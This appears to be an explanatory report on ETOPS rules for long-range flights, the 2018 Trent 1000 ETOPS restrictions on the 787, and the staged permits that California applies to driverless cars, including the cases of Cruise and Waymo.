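In June 2000 the FAA assigned a working group of its rulemaking advisory committee to draft the rule. The group had more than 50 members, from US and foreign airlines, aircraft and engine manufacturers, pilots' unions, industry associations and organizations that support the families of accident victims. The FAA, ICAO and the European authorities also sent people.

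The group was to develop requirements for flights beyond 180 minutes "up to whatever extent that may be justified", but the FAA required anyone proposing stricter rules for existing approvals, up to 207 minutes, to supply data defining the unsafe condition. This requirement protected airlines from expensive rules based on a hunch, but also made it hard to act on a danger that had not yet caused trouble. The worst causes of failure shared by both engines are often dangers of this kind.

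The group had a year to deliver a consensus document but took two, and the FAA published the document in 2003 with few changes. Its main recommendations were to let twin-engine aircraft fly throughout the world and to apply many of the ETOPS rules to three- and four-engine aircraft flying more than 180 minutes from an airport.

European regulators had taken part, but the Joint Aviation Authorities and Britain's regulator still thought the design requirements too prescriptive for a regulation. They wanted them in guidance, so that a manufacturer could agree on other methods with its regulator. The FAA answered that two manufacturers had nearly all the experience so far, and newcomers needed to know what had worked. The French manufacturer Dassault asked to see the accompanying guidance before comments closed. The FAA refused, and published its draft, *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-42B,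 Extended Operations (ETOPS) and Polar Operations* (2007), eight months after the rule.

### Thirty-five years without a rule

Companies that built or flew aircraft with three and four engines objected most loudly. They had flown long routes for 35 years without ETOPS rules, and said this showed the rules were unnecessary and far too expensive. Qantas called the proposal commercially motivated and warned that it would stop nearly all flights from Australia to the United States, South America and Africa.

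The FAA replied that the past 35 years were a poor guide because flying had changed. Most earlier flights had stayed reasonably close to airports. Now airlines were starting to use routes over the North Pole, where US operators made 1,600 flights in 2004 and the industry expected 39,000 a year from all operators by 2010. Airports were also becoming scarcer. The US military had abandoned its fields at Adak in the Aleutians and on Wake Island, and Canada had stopped subsidizing its airports.

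Extra engines also do nothing about a fire or a hole in the cabin. The FAA put the rate of cargo fires at about one in 10 million flight hours, and one of its offices had received five reports of them between 1999 and 2004. Loss of cabin pressure was more common. Airbus had counted nearly 3,000 cases since 1959 and estimated 3.5 per million flight hours from failures of the pressurization system alone. In a Boeing sample of 73 cases in cruise, 33 were on aircraft with more than two engines. (The sample doesn't show which type has the higher rate, because it doesn't say how many hours each type flew.)

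Existing rules required these aircraft to carry enough oxygen for a loss of cabin pressure, but not enough fuel to fly to an airport at the low altitude this would require. Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft with normal reserves on a 16-hour flight. If it lost cabin pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours after takeoff, it would not have enough fuel to reach its destination or return at 10,000 feet, and would run out unless there was another airport on the way.

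The FAA's figures show why operators had not noticed the problem and how much the rule could achieve. The industry expected about 3,200 flights a year over the far southern oceans and Antarctica by 2010. If each flight spent two hours in areas more than 180 minutes from an airport, a cargo fire would happen during that part of a flight about once in 1,600 years, and a loss of pressure about once in 45. At those rates, a clean record of 35 years is unsurprising with or without a rule. The case for carrying more fuel is fairly strong, but whether these few flights need more fire suppression depends on how bad the outcome of a fire would be.

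The FAA kept the fuel requirement and the principle that large aircraft need a planned diversion airport, but it gave way on much else.

| Proposed in 2003 | Adopted in 2007 |
|---|---|
| ETOPS maintenance program for three- and four-engine aircraft | Dropped |
| ETOPS rules for cargo aircraft with more than two engines | Dropped, except for some polar requirements |
| Larger fire service (category 7) at every alternate for limits beyond 180 minutes | Needed at only one airport within the limit |
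| Plans for looking after stranded passengers on ETOPS flights in general | Only for airports used beyond 180 minutes or near the poles |

It also gave operators of larger aircraft six years to extend their cargo fire suppression, which on many 747s lasted only 90 minutes. Three- and four-engine aircraft built before February 2015 did not need the new design approval. The agency admitted that the economic benefits it had claimed for these operators were based on the mistaken assumption that the rule would open routes they were already free to fly.

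After these changes, the FAA estimated the cost at $20.9 million over 16 years for everyone affected. Operators and US manufacturers of the larger airliners would pay $7.7 million of that, or less than $500,000 a year combined. The complaint about cost was no longer convincing at that price, in large part because of the concessions.

### What limits a twin after 2007

The rule let twins go beyond 180 minutes only in certain areas.

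| Area | Limit | When an airline may use it |
|---|---|---|
| North Pacific | 207 minutes | On single flights, when no airport within 180 minutes is usable |
| North polar area and the Pacific north of the equator | 240 minutes | On single flights, for reasons such as extreme weather |
| South Pacific, South Atlantic and Indian Ocean | 240 minutes | Routinely |
| The same southern oceans and the south polar area | Beyond 240 minutes | Routinely, between named pairs of cities |

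The North Atlantic has enough airports that no airline needs more than 180 minutes there. In the northern areas, each airline defines "extreme weather", but its definition needs the FAA's acceptance. Airbus had asked for firmer criteria.

Every limit beyond 180 minutes, except the 207-minute allowance, requires a world-fleet rate of at most 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. At that rate, two independent engine failures are about a hundredth as likely per flight hour as a cargo fire, even in EASA's example of a ten-hour diversion. The FAA therefore stopped using engine reliability to set an aircraft's diversion time limit.

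That left the supplies that run out, above all the gas that suppresses a cargo fire. Beyond 180 minutes, dispatchers have to allow for wind when they calculate how long these supplies must last. For example, an aircraft flying at 400 knots on one engine takes 240 minutes to reach an airport 1,600 nautical miles away in still air, but about 274 minutes against a 50-knot headwind.

- For a cargo fire, dispatchers assume that both engines are running. At a normal speed of 480 knots, the diversion takes 223 minutes, and the 15-minute margin brings the gas supply needed to 238.
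- For the next system to run out, they assume one engine. The diversion takes 274 minutes, so that system has to last 289.

The lower figure for fires saves weight, but it relies on cargo fires and engine failures having separate causes. If they do, then at the FAA's rates both would happen on the same diversion about once in 125 billion flight hours.

When the FAA set fuel requirements, it did not assume that engine failure and loss of cabin pressure were independent. Qantas argued that the two would hardly ever coincide and that ordinary reserves would cover the case. The FAA pointed out that an engine had already burst and punctured a cabin. Airlines therefore have to carry enough fuel for both together, and on some aircraft the size of the tanks may limit how far from an airport they can fly.

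Flights beyond 180 minutes require satellite voice communication, which has no time limit of its own. VHF radio reaches less than 200 miles, and long-distance HF radio can fail when the sun is active. In March 2004 such a failure left the crew of a test flight unable to report their position, and they turned back. Airlines said that HF radio and text messages were enough, but the FAA thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to type on a small keypad during an emergency in turbulence. It accepted HF or text messages north of 82 degrees latitude, where the satellites are out of reach.

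### Longer routes and fewer engines

Air New Zealand made the first flight under a 240-minute limit in 2011, with a 777 from Los Angeles to Auckland. It could have flown the route under a 180-minute limit, but the new limit let it take a slightly more direct path and save fuel. Air New Zealand also made the first flights under a 330-minute limit, between Auckland and Buenos Aires in December 2015. In 1999, the Allied Pilots Association had named that market as the only one out of reach.

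By the time the Boeing 787 entered service, the constraint had moved from the engines to other aircraft systems. Both of its engine types had qualified for 330 minutes by 2011, but the aircraft started with 180 because Boeing still had to add the low-fuel warnings that the 2007 rule required. DeSantis thinks the delay probably led United to cancel a planned route from Houston to New Zealand. The FAA approved the 787 for 330 minutes in 2014. The same year EASA approved the A350, a long-range twin from Airbus, which had opposed 207 minutes. The A350 was approved for up to 370 minutes, about 2,500 nautical miles on one engine, which leaves little of the world out of reach except the area around the South Pole.

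Four-engine airliners lost their main regulatory advantage as regulators extended twin-engine flights. By late 1991, US airlines were already making more Atlantic crossings with twins than with larger aircraft. Airbus ended production of the A340 in 2011 after selling 377, while the twin-engine A330 had passed 1,000 sales by 2013. The two shared most of their design, which makes their sales easier to compare than those of most aircraft, although the A340 was meant for longer routes. Airbus delivered the last A380 in 2021, and Boeing delivered the last 747 in 2023.

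ETOPS removed the rule that had made airlines buy four-engine aircraft despite their fuel and maintenance costs. Other problems also hurt sales. McDonnell Douglas sold only 200 of its three-engine MD-11, partly because the aircraft had less range and burned more fuel than promised.

### What the industry's influence changed

DeSantis credits the success of ETOPS to a technically capable regulator and to manufacturers with a strong interest in safety. Boeing had seen McDonnell Douglas lose orders for the DC-10 after one crashed in Chicago in 1979. But an interest in safety can't be enough by itself, since it did not prevent the 787's battery failures or the 737 MAX's accidents.

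In the 1980s the industry's involvement made the standard stricter in some ways. Under ICAO's old recommendation, twins without extra generators or longer-lasting fire suppression were already flying about as far from airports as the 120-minute limit later allowed. Boeing offered both features to win over a skeptical regulator. Only the manufacturers and airlines had the engine records, maintenance data and design knowledge to write workable requirements, and the FAA could check much of what they supplied. For example, a shutdown rate was hard to fake for long because many airlines reported on the same engine.

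Competition also helped, because Airbus and McDonnell Douglas had good reason to look for weaknesses in Boeing's case, and Boeing had good reason to look for safety weaknesses in four-engine aircraft, as its study of cabin pressure shows. This check worked best where the companies' interests conflicted. When they all wanted to save money, only pilots and foreign regulators objected, and they usually lost.

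The fuel reserve is the clearest case. When the FAA applied the 5% margin to the forecast wind instead of the diversion fuel, the British pilots' association pointed out that fuel gauges alone can be off by 1% to 1.5%, and asked for a margin of at least 3% of the fuel. Britain's regulator wanted to keep the 5% unless an airline could justify less. The FAA rejected both requests, citing better forecasts and nearly two decades of experience. The change was probably safe, since a diverting aircraft also carries fuel for ice and for 15 minutes of circling, but it reduced a margin to the airlines' benefit.

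The FAA had also paid for an assessment by people with no stake in selling aircraft. The resulting Massachusetts Institute of Technology report of 1987 warned that headwinds could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, which was longer than the fire suppression was designed to last. The 2007 rule finally took wind into account for limits beyond 180 minutes. The report also noted that the FAA did not require airlines to practice diversions on one engine, although airlines that had done so voluntarily had found problems. The Air Line Pilots Association had to file a freedom-of-information request to see the report. The FAA resisted the request at first, then released the report in April 1988, a year after it was completed.

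## How permission was cut back: the Trent 1000 in 2018

When the FAA approved the Boeing 787 for 330 minutes in 2014, it was no longer using engine reliability to set the limit. In April 2018 it cut the limit to 140 minutes for 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines, because the failure of one engine could make the other more likely to fail.

The Trent 1000 is one of two engine types available for the 787. In May 2011, months before the 787 carried its first passengers, Rolls-Royce (2011) announced that the FAA had approved the engine for 330-minute ETOPS. By March 2016 it had shut down in flight only four times, a rate of no more than about 0.002 per 1,000 engine-hours, or a fifth of the limit for the longest diversions.

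### Cracks in two sets of blades

The Trent 1000 has three rotors, each with a turbine driven by hot gas. The middle rotor's turbine turns a compressor, which squeezes air on its way to the burner. Airlines found cracks in both the turbine blades and the compressor blades, and the two sets of cracks had different causes.

The turbine cracks appeared first, in early 2016, according to the aviation website AirInsight. Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 durability improvement explained* attributes them to corrosion by airborne pollutants, whose levels vary greatly from airport to airport. The company designed more resistant blades, but only approved overhaul shops could install them, and many engines were waiting. It therefore used a computer model to predict, from each engine's history, how many flights the engine could make before a crack became dangerous. From April 2017, EASA required airlines to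 remove engines by the predicted deadline, which included a safety margin.

On November 26, 2016, a 787 flown by the Singapore airline Scoot was descending toward Singapore with 351 people on board when the crew heard a bang and one engine shut down. The aircraft landed safely. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau reported that a compressor blade had broken off and that seven others in the same row had cracks (*Boeing B787, Registration 9V-OJF Engine Failure*, 2017). Rolls-Royce then checked nine similar engines in its workshops for routine service and found cracks in four. Two more Scoot engines lost compressor blades in June and July 2017.

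Nine engines are a small sample, and engines due for service may be more worn than most. But if only 5% of engines had cracks, the chance of finding four or more in nine would be below 0.1%. The workshop check therefore revealed a widespread problem, which could not have been inferred from the count of three broken engines. In October 2017 the investigators still did not know what had started the cracks. Rolls-Royce had found no evidence of a manufacturing fault, defective material or excessive stress. It developed an ultrasonic check for engines still on the wing, to be repeated within 200 flights.

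On December 5, 2017, a turbine blade broke on an Air New Zealand 787 climbing out of Auckland for Tokyo. The crew shut the engine down and turned back. The next day a turbine blade broke on another of the airline's 787s, which was flying to Buenos Aires, the route of the first 330-minute flights. That crew only reduced the engine's thrust before returning, so the event would not count as a shutdown under the FAA's definition.

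New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission gives the engines' histories in its *Interim report AO-2017-009* (2018). The first engine failed after 1,545 flights, with 75 left before its deadline, and the second failed after 1,453, with 192 left. Rolls-Royce had not adjusted the model for Air New Zealand because it had examined too few of the airline's blades. Before December, it had added no extra margin for airlines with little data. After the failures, it moved Air New Zealand's deadlines 400 flights earlier and made similar changes for other airlines with little data. Under the new deadlines, both engines would have been removed before they failed.

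Air New Zealand voluntarily lowered its limit from 330 minutes to 240. On December 21, EASA ordered airlines to "de-pair" heavily used engines so that no aircraft had two of them. De-pairing reduces the risk of a double failure even if every engine stays in service. Suppose a worn engine is ten times as likely to fail as a fresh one, and that failures are independent. If one aircraft has two worn engines and another has two fresh ones, their relative risks of a double failure are 100 and 1, or 101 in total. If each has one worn and one fresh engine, the total is 20. The expected number of engine failures stays the same.

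### How one failure could lead to another

Rolls-Royce eventually traced the compressor cracks to vibration. According to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 durability*, the engine has fewer fan blades than most earlier engines of similar power. The fan, at the front, leaves a wake that reaches the compressor blades behind it. At certain speeds, temperatures and altitudes, the pulses in the wake match a blade's natural frequency and the vibration builds up, an effect called resonance. AirInsight reports that the resulting tiny cracks grew larger after about 1,000 flights.

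The conditions for resonance made the fault especially dangerous for ETOPS. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the order of April 17, explained that blades in the compressor's second row resonated at high thrust. After one engine fails, the other may run at maximum continuous thrust for the whole diversion, which would expose it to the vibration that breaks its blades. Existing cracks would make a second failure even more likely.

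EASA's risk formula doubles the usual failure rate for the remaining engine. With an overall rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that gives the second engine about a 1 in 9,000 chance of failing during a 330-minute diversion. If resonance instead raised the rate fiftyfold, the chance would be about 1 in 360, but the ordinary shutdown record would look almost the same. Fifty is only an illustration, since the FAA wrote of a significant increase without giving a figure.

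Normal flights rarely put an engine through the conditions of a diversion. An engine usually cruises at lower thrust and passes through each altitude quickly during a climb. If the other engine fails, it may have to run for hours at high thrust and at a lower altitude than usual. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0084R1* (2018) therefore covered flights that had spent more than 30 minutes below 25,000 feet with one engine shut down or at reduced power. After such a flight, the airline had to inspect the other engine before the aircraft flew again.

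All eight known turbine failures happened during takeoff or climb, when stress on the engine is highest. An airport was close by each time, but the pattern suggested that the blades were most likely to fail under high thrust. In March 2018 TAIC's investigators drafted a warning that an engine with the old turbine blades might not last through a long diversion. They suggested that EASA consider to what extent such engines should remain eligible for ETOPS.

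The shutdown limit would probably not have forced regulators to act. About 170 aircraft had the affected Package C version of the engine. If they flew ten hours a day, they would accumulate about 1.24 million engine-hours a year and could have 12 shutdowns in that time without exceeding the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. The Singapore and New Zealand reports account for at most nine shutdowns from broken blades over about two years, up to the end of 2017. Shutdowns from other causes would add to that, but the rate could easily have stayed within the limit while the blades were cracking.

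### What the tests had covered

The engine had passed demanding tests. According to Rolls-Royce, engineers ran it in simulated high-altitude air during certification, restarted it, exposed it to ice and birds, and used an explosive charge to blow off a fan blade at full speed. An upgraded engine for the 787-9 completed a 150-hour endurance test in 2012. The standard ETOPS test adds 3,000 simulated flights and three long diversions. For a 330-minute approval, those diversions total 16.5 hours at maximum continuous thrust.

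Another requirement, the US rule reprinted in Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 33.83*, directly addresses resonance. It calls for vibration surveys across the engine's full range of speeds and air conditions, and manufacturers may combine tests with analysis and experience. In 2006 guidance, the FAA acknowledged that the number of instruments and the range of air inlet conditions can limit a test of a complete engine, and it allowed separate tests of engine sections to fill the gaps.

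Rolls-Royce and the regulators haven't publicly explained why the surveys missed the fault. The tests probably simulated enough flights, since 3,000 is three times as many as the cracks needed to grow. A more likely reason is that the long ground tests didn't reproduce the air at the altitudes where the blades resonated, and the shorter altitude tests didn't measure the right blades under the right conditions. In 2018 Rolls-Royce ran an engine with cracked compressor parts on the ground for ten hours at maximum continuous thrust, and the cracks did not grow. That result fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the danger was smaller than the regulators feared.

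The turbine fault depended on polluted air at particular airports, so a test in clean air had little chance of finding it.

### From 330 minutes to 140

The FAA's order took effect on the day of publication and gave airlines three days to put the new limit in their flight manuals. The 140-minute limit matched a cautious limit that Rolls-Royce had set on running one engine alone at maximum continuous thrust.

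If the remaining engine were equally likely to fail in every minute of a diversion, cutting the time from 330 minutes to 140 would reduce its chance of failing by 58%. The benefit could be greater for metal fatigue, because a crack takes time to grow. But the shorter limit could not protect an aircraft whose blades were already close to breaking, so inspections were also needed. EASA required airlines to check the second-row blades at least every 80 flights and to remove any engine with a crack. Many aircraft needed a check before their next ETOPS flight.

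According to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s*, Rolls-Royce counted 380 affected engines in service, and Boeing estimated that they powered about a quarter of all 787s. Only 14 of the aircraft were registered in the US. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018), which alerted other countries' regulators, put the world fleet at about 262 aircraft and 21 operators. Since 380 engines can fully equip only 190 aircraft, the figure of 262 probably includes 787s with other versions of the engine.

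The FAA estimated the cost to US operators at $1,190, for one hour's work per aircraft to insert new pages in the manual. The estimate excluded the cost of longer routes, substitute aircraft and lost flights.

At 400 knots on one engine, cutting the limit from 330 minutes to 140 shrank the radius of the circle around each airport from 2,200 nautical miles to about 930, leaving 18% of its area. Most airlines lost less, as only two that TAIC knew of had permission for 330 minutes on the 787. The 140-minute limit was still long enough for crossing the North Atlantic.

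Air New Zealand, one of the two, expected to keep serving all its international destinations by changing aircraft and departure times on some routes, according to *FAA moves on Rolls-Royce Trent engine troubles* (Creedy, 2018). Its larger 777s and half of its smaller ones still had 330-minute approval, and the rest had 240 minutes. An airline with only the affected 787s would have had fewer options.

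Inspections grounded some aircraft altogether. AirInsight reports that nearly 30% of engines failed inspection and that the number of grounded 787s peaked at just below 50 in mid-2018, as airlines waited for parts and space in repair shops.

### Repair and restoration

Rolls-Royce redesigned the compressor blade, moving some of its mass toward the edges to change how it vibrated. The company first put the revised blades on a test engine in June 2018. The FAA and EASA approved them by the end of the year, and FlightGlobal reported in January 2019 that installation had begun.

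Regulators restored permission based on the condition of the engines. From April 2018, a 787 with new or refurbished blades of the old design in both engines could fly without the ETOPS restriction until those blades had made 300 flights. Aircraft with the redesigned blades were allowed 330 minutes, with no 300-flight cutoff. In October 2019, about 18 months after the cut, the FAA raised the limit from 140 minutes to 180 for Package C aircraft still waiting for the redesigned blades, according to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*.

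Meanwhile, a rule in the Federal Register also limited ETOPS for the older Package B engines from February 2019, because their blades resonated too, though less severely. Any 787 that could fly with two different versions of the engine had to obey the limits for both.

The turbine problem also returned in August 2019, when a Norwegian 787 had an engine failure after leaving Rome. Aviation Week's *Rolls-Royce Accelerates Trent Blade Swaps, Alters Risk Modeling* linked the failure to turbine blades that had cracked before their life limits, as Air New Zealand's had. The larger margins of 2017 had not made the deadlines reliable for every engine, so Rolls-Royce changed its calculations again and sped up the removal of certain older blades.

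### The A320neo order

Two months before the Trent order, EASA restricted some Pratt & Whitney engines on a smaller twin, the Airbus A320neo. The trade publication AIN (2018) reported that Pratt & Whitney had changed a part in mid-2017 to make a compressor seal last longer. Engines with the change entered service in December, and by February they had caused four in-flight shutdowns or abandoned takeoffs.

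EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2018-0041-E* (2018), issued on February 9, imposed two restrictions:

- After one more flight, an aircraft with even one affected engine could not fly ETOPS.
- After three more flights, no aircraft could fly at all with two affected engines.

EASA did not yet know the root cause, but it knew that the problem was concentrated in engines with the modified part, and it could identify those engines by serial number. An aircraft with one suspect engine and one older engine could stay in service if it flew close to airports, and the fault could no longer stop both of its engines on the same flight.

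### What made a quick cut possible

Regulators were already collecting data when the trouble began. The US rule reprinted by CustomsMobile requires manufacturers in its reporting program to report every engine shutdown, the fleet's hours, and which airlines fly ETOPS, with their diversion limits. For the Trent, EASA also made airlines report each inspection to Rolls-Royce within 30 days, even if they found no crack. Including the clean results lets engineers estimate what share of engines have the fault.

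But Rolls-Royce identified the resonance, which reports of failures had not revealed, and Boeing passed the finding to the FAA. The regulators therefore depended on a manufacturer to investigate and disclose a fault that was very expensive for it.

Regulators could respond moderately because ETOPS limits are set in minutes. Guidance from the GCAA, the aviation regulator of the United Arab Emirates, describes diversion time as a continuous curve against engine reliability, with steps only where practical. The FAA could therefore shorten the permitted diversion time without grounding the aircraft. If it had been able to choose only between full permission and none, it might have waited for stronger evidence before disrupting a quarter of the 787 fleet.

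The FAA could also act before asking for comments. It normally has to publish a proposal first, but US law allows an exception for "good cause". The agency cited the risk that both engines could lose thrust and force a landing, and it accepted comments afterward. Boeing soon corrected some of the new flight-manual limits, and the FAA replaced the order on April 26. It judged the original order safe to use until the replacement took effect.

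Regulators cut the approval soon after the resonance was discovered, but nearly 17 months after the Scoot failure. For about the last six of those months, the Singapore report had been public, showing cracks in four of nine engines and no known cause. Regulators had ordered inspections but left the design's 330-minute approval in place. EASA acted faster on the A320neo, stopping ETOPS about two months after the modified engines entered service, without waiting for an explanation. That restriction was easier to impose because it covered a small, identifiable group of new engines, whereas inspecting the Trent seemed a less costly alternative to restricting it. But inspections could only find cracks that had already formed, not show whether a long diversion would make them grow faster.

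## Staged permission for driverless cars and smaller airline crews

ETOPS let aircraft fly farther from an airport, but two pilots still flew them. In two newer cases, regulators had to decide how much driving or flying to automate. California has allowed driverless cars onto its roads in stages and has withdrawn some of that permission after problems with the cars. EASA studied whether one airline pilot could fly alone in cruise while the other rests, and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having both pilots at the controls.

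### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages that a company must go through in order.

| Stage | At the wheel | Test miles needed first, cars | Test miles needed first, heavy trucks |
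|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Deployment | Nobody | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

The company must spread these miles across the whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which it wants the vehicles to drive themselves.

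Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, the company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles are safe enough for their intended use. The DMV approves deployment if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Unlike the FAA, which limits engine shutdowns, the DMV sets no maximum crash rate, so it relies more on judgment. It doesn't ask for all the evidence behind the safety case, which California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* calls potentially "highly technical and voluminous", but it can request more and consult outside experts.

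The California DMV requires an updated safety case and, for cars, another 25,000 test miles before a company can widen its permit. This applies to a new type of road, a new area, a different vehicle model, different hours, worse weather, or a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. The list does not include new driving software, although an update can change how every car in a fleet behaves. But EASA asks manufacturers to reassess any change to an ETOPS aircraft or engine.

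Companies can't charge the public for rides during testing, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*. A paid robotaxi service also needs approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2026 the commission approved a January application from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to serve a larger area and use a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already accepted (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). The commission reviewed Waymo's plan for keeping passengers safe.

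Few companies get far through the process. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, six that had received permits to test without one, and three that had received permits to deploy driverless cars.

### What the test miles can show

The required 50,000 miles is about what four American drivers cover in a year. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car that crashed three times as often would still have a 57% chance. The mileage requirement can expose common faults, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The European waiting period for the 777 had the same weakness.

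Miles with a test driver are even harder to interpret, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that would have revealed a problem. California used to make companies report every "disengagement", meaning each time the car or the driver switched the automation off. The DMV dropped this measure in 2026 because it included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic.

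The industry had asked for the change, much as airlines had asked the FAA not to count engines that relight themselves. The new measure should be more consistent between companies, since a cautious test driver no longer makes a car look worse. But a precautionary takeover sometimes prevents a crash, and that takeover won't count if the system was working as designed but misjudged the situation.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to prove their safety statistically. Crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles,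 or 400 years for the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars into public use. That is still true of a test fleet of that size. Waymo has since driven nearly the first of those distances, but mostly while carrying passengers, after regulators let it start on much weaker statistical evidence.

### Cruise loses its permits

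Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the utilities commission let both companies charge for rides at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and Cruise agreed.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let the company keep its permit to test with a driver.

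The DMV gave two main reasons. It considered the cars unsafe, and it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by showing officials a video that ended before the car began to drag the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the company found that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that nobody told the officials about the dragging.

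In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software. Any of them could have failed in the same way, so one accident justified changing the whole fleet, whatever its crash rate. But the DMV needed Cruise's recording to find out what had happened, just as the FAA had needed Rolls-Royce's analysis of the Trent 1000 in 2018. A regulator can't easily judge whether a smaller restriction would be enough if it can't trust the company's account. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

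The 2026 rules give the DMV explicit powers that are stronger than a request but weaker than a suspension. It can reduce the number of cars, restrict the hours, roads, areas and weather in which they operate, and require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". The company may then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

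### Waymo's 271 million miles

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes over 271 million miles. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

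With 185 crashes, chance has little effect on the result. If the figure for human drivers is right, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 84%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in that figure.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, describe how the company calculates its human benchmark in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They start from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the places where Waymo operates. They give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and add an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police. For both Waymo's cars and human drivers, they count every crash a vehicle was involved in, whoever caused it.

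These adjustments greatly affect the result. Waymo's rate, about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, is close to the national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles that Kalra and Paddock used for all drivers. The two are not directly comparable because the national figure counts injured people rather than vehicles in crashes, includes freeways and quiet rural roads, and leaves out unreported injuries. City streets have far more crashes per mile, so a local benchmark is the right choice. But if the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, the reduction would be 64% instead of 82%.

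An outside study makes an error that large look less likely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reported, but still large.

Deaths are too rare to analyze in the same way. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and by the end of 2025 at least two people had in fact died in crashes involving a Waymo. In one, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In the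 other, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by a third vehicle.

If those were the only two deaths through June 2026, the 95% interval would run from about 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, or from a twelfth of the national rate to two and a half times it. That calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and there is no sign that the Waymo drove badly in either crash.

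Serious crashes provide better, though indirect, evidence. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's figure. A car that avoids most serious crashes probably avoids most deaths too. This would not hold if the automation had a rare fault that killed people without first causing many injuries, and 271 million miles is too few to rule that out.

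### Off the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so freeways account for a small part of its record. Kusano and colleagues excluded freeways from their comparison.

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company accepted restrictions and made changes, and TechCrunch reported in June that it was recalling nearly 4,000 cars to deal with the problem. In November three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. That week another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. It cited "recurring incursions" into places where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

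Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collision or injury (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Freeway service had covered five of its areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

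The incursions would not have shown up in Waymo's injury statistics, just as cracked blades barely affected the Trent 1000's shutdown rate. The DMV acted on a known fault that could kill a road worker. Three cars entered one closure, which also suggests a shared cause. They run the same driving software, so a scene that misleads one car can mislead the next, just as all three engines of Eastern Flight 855 lost oil because each was missing the same seal.

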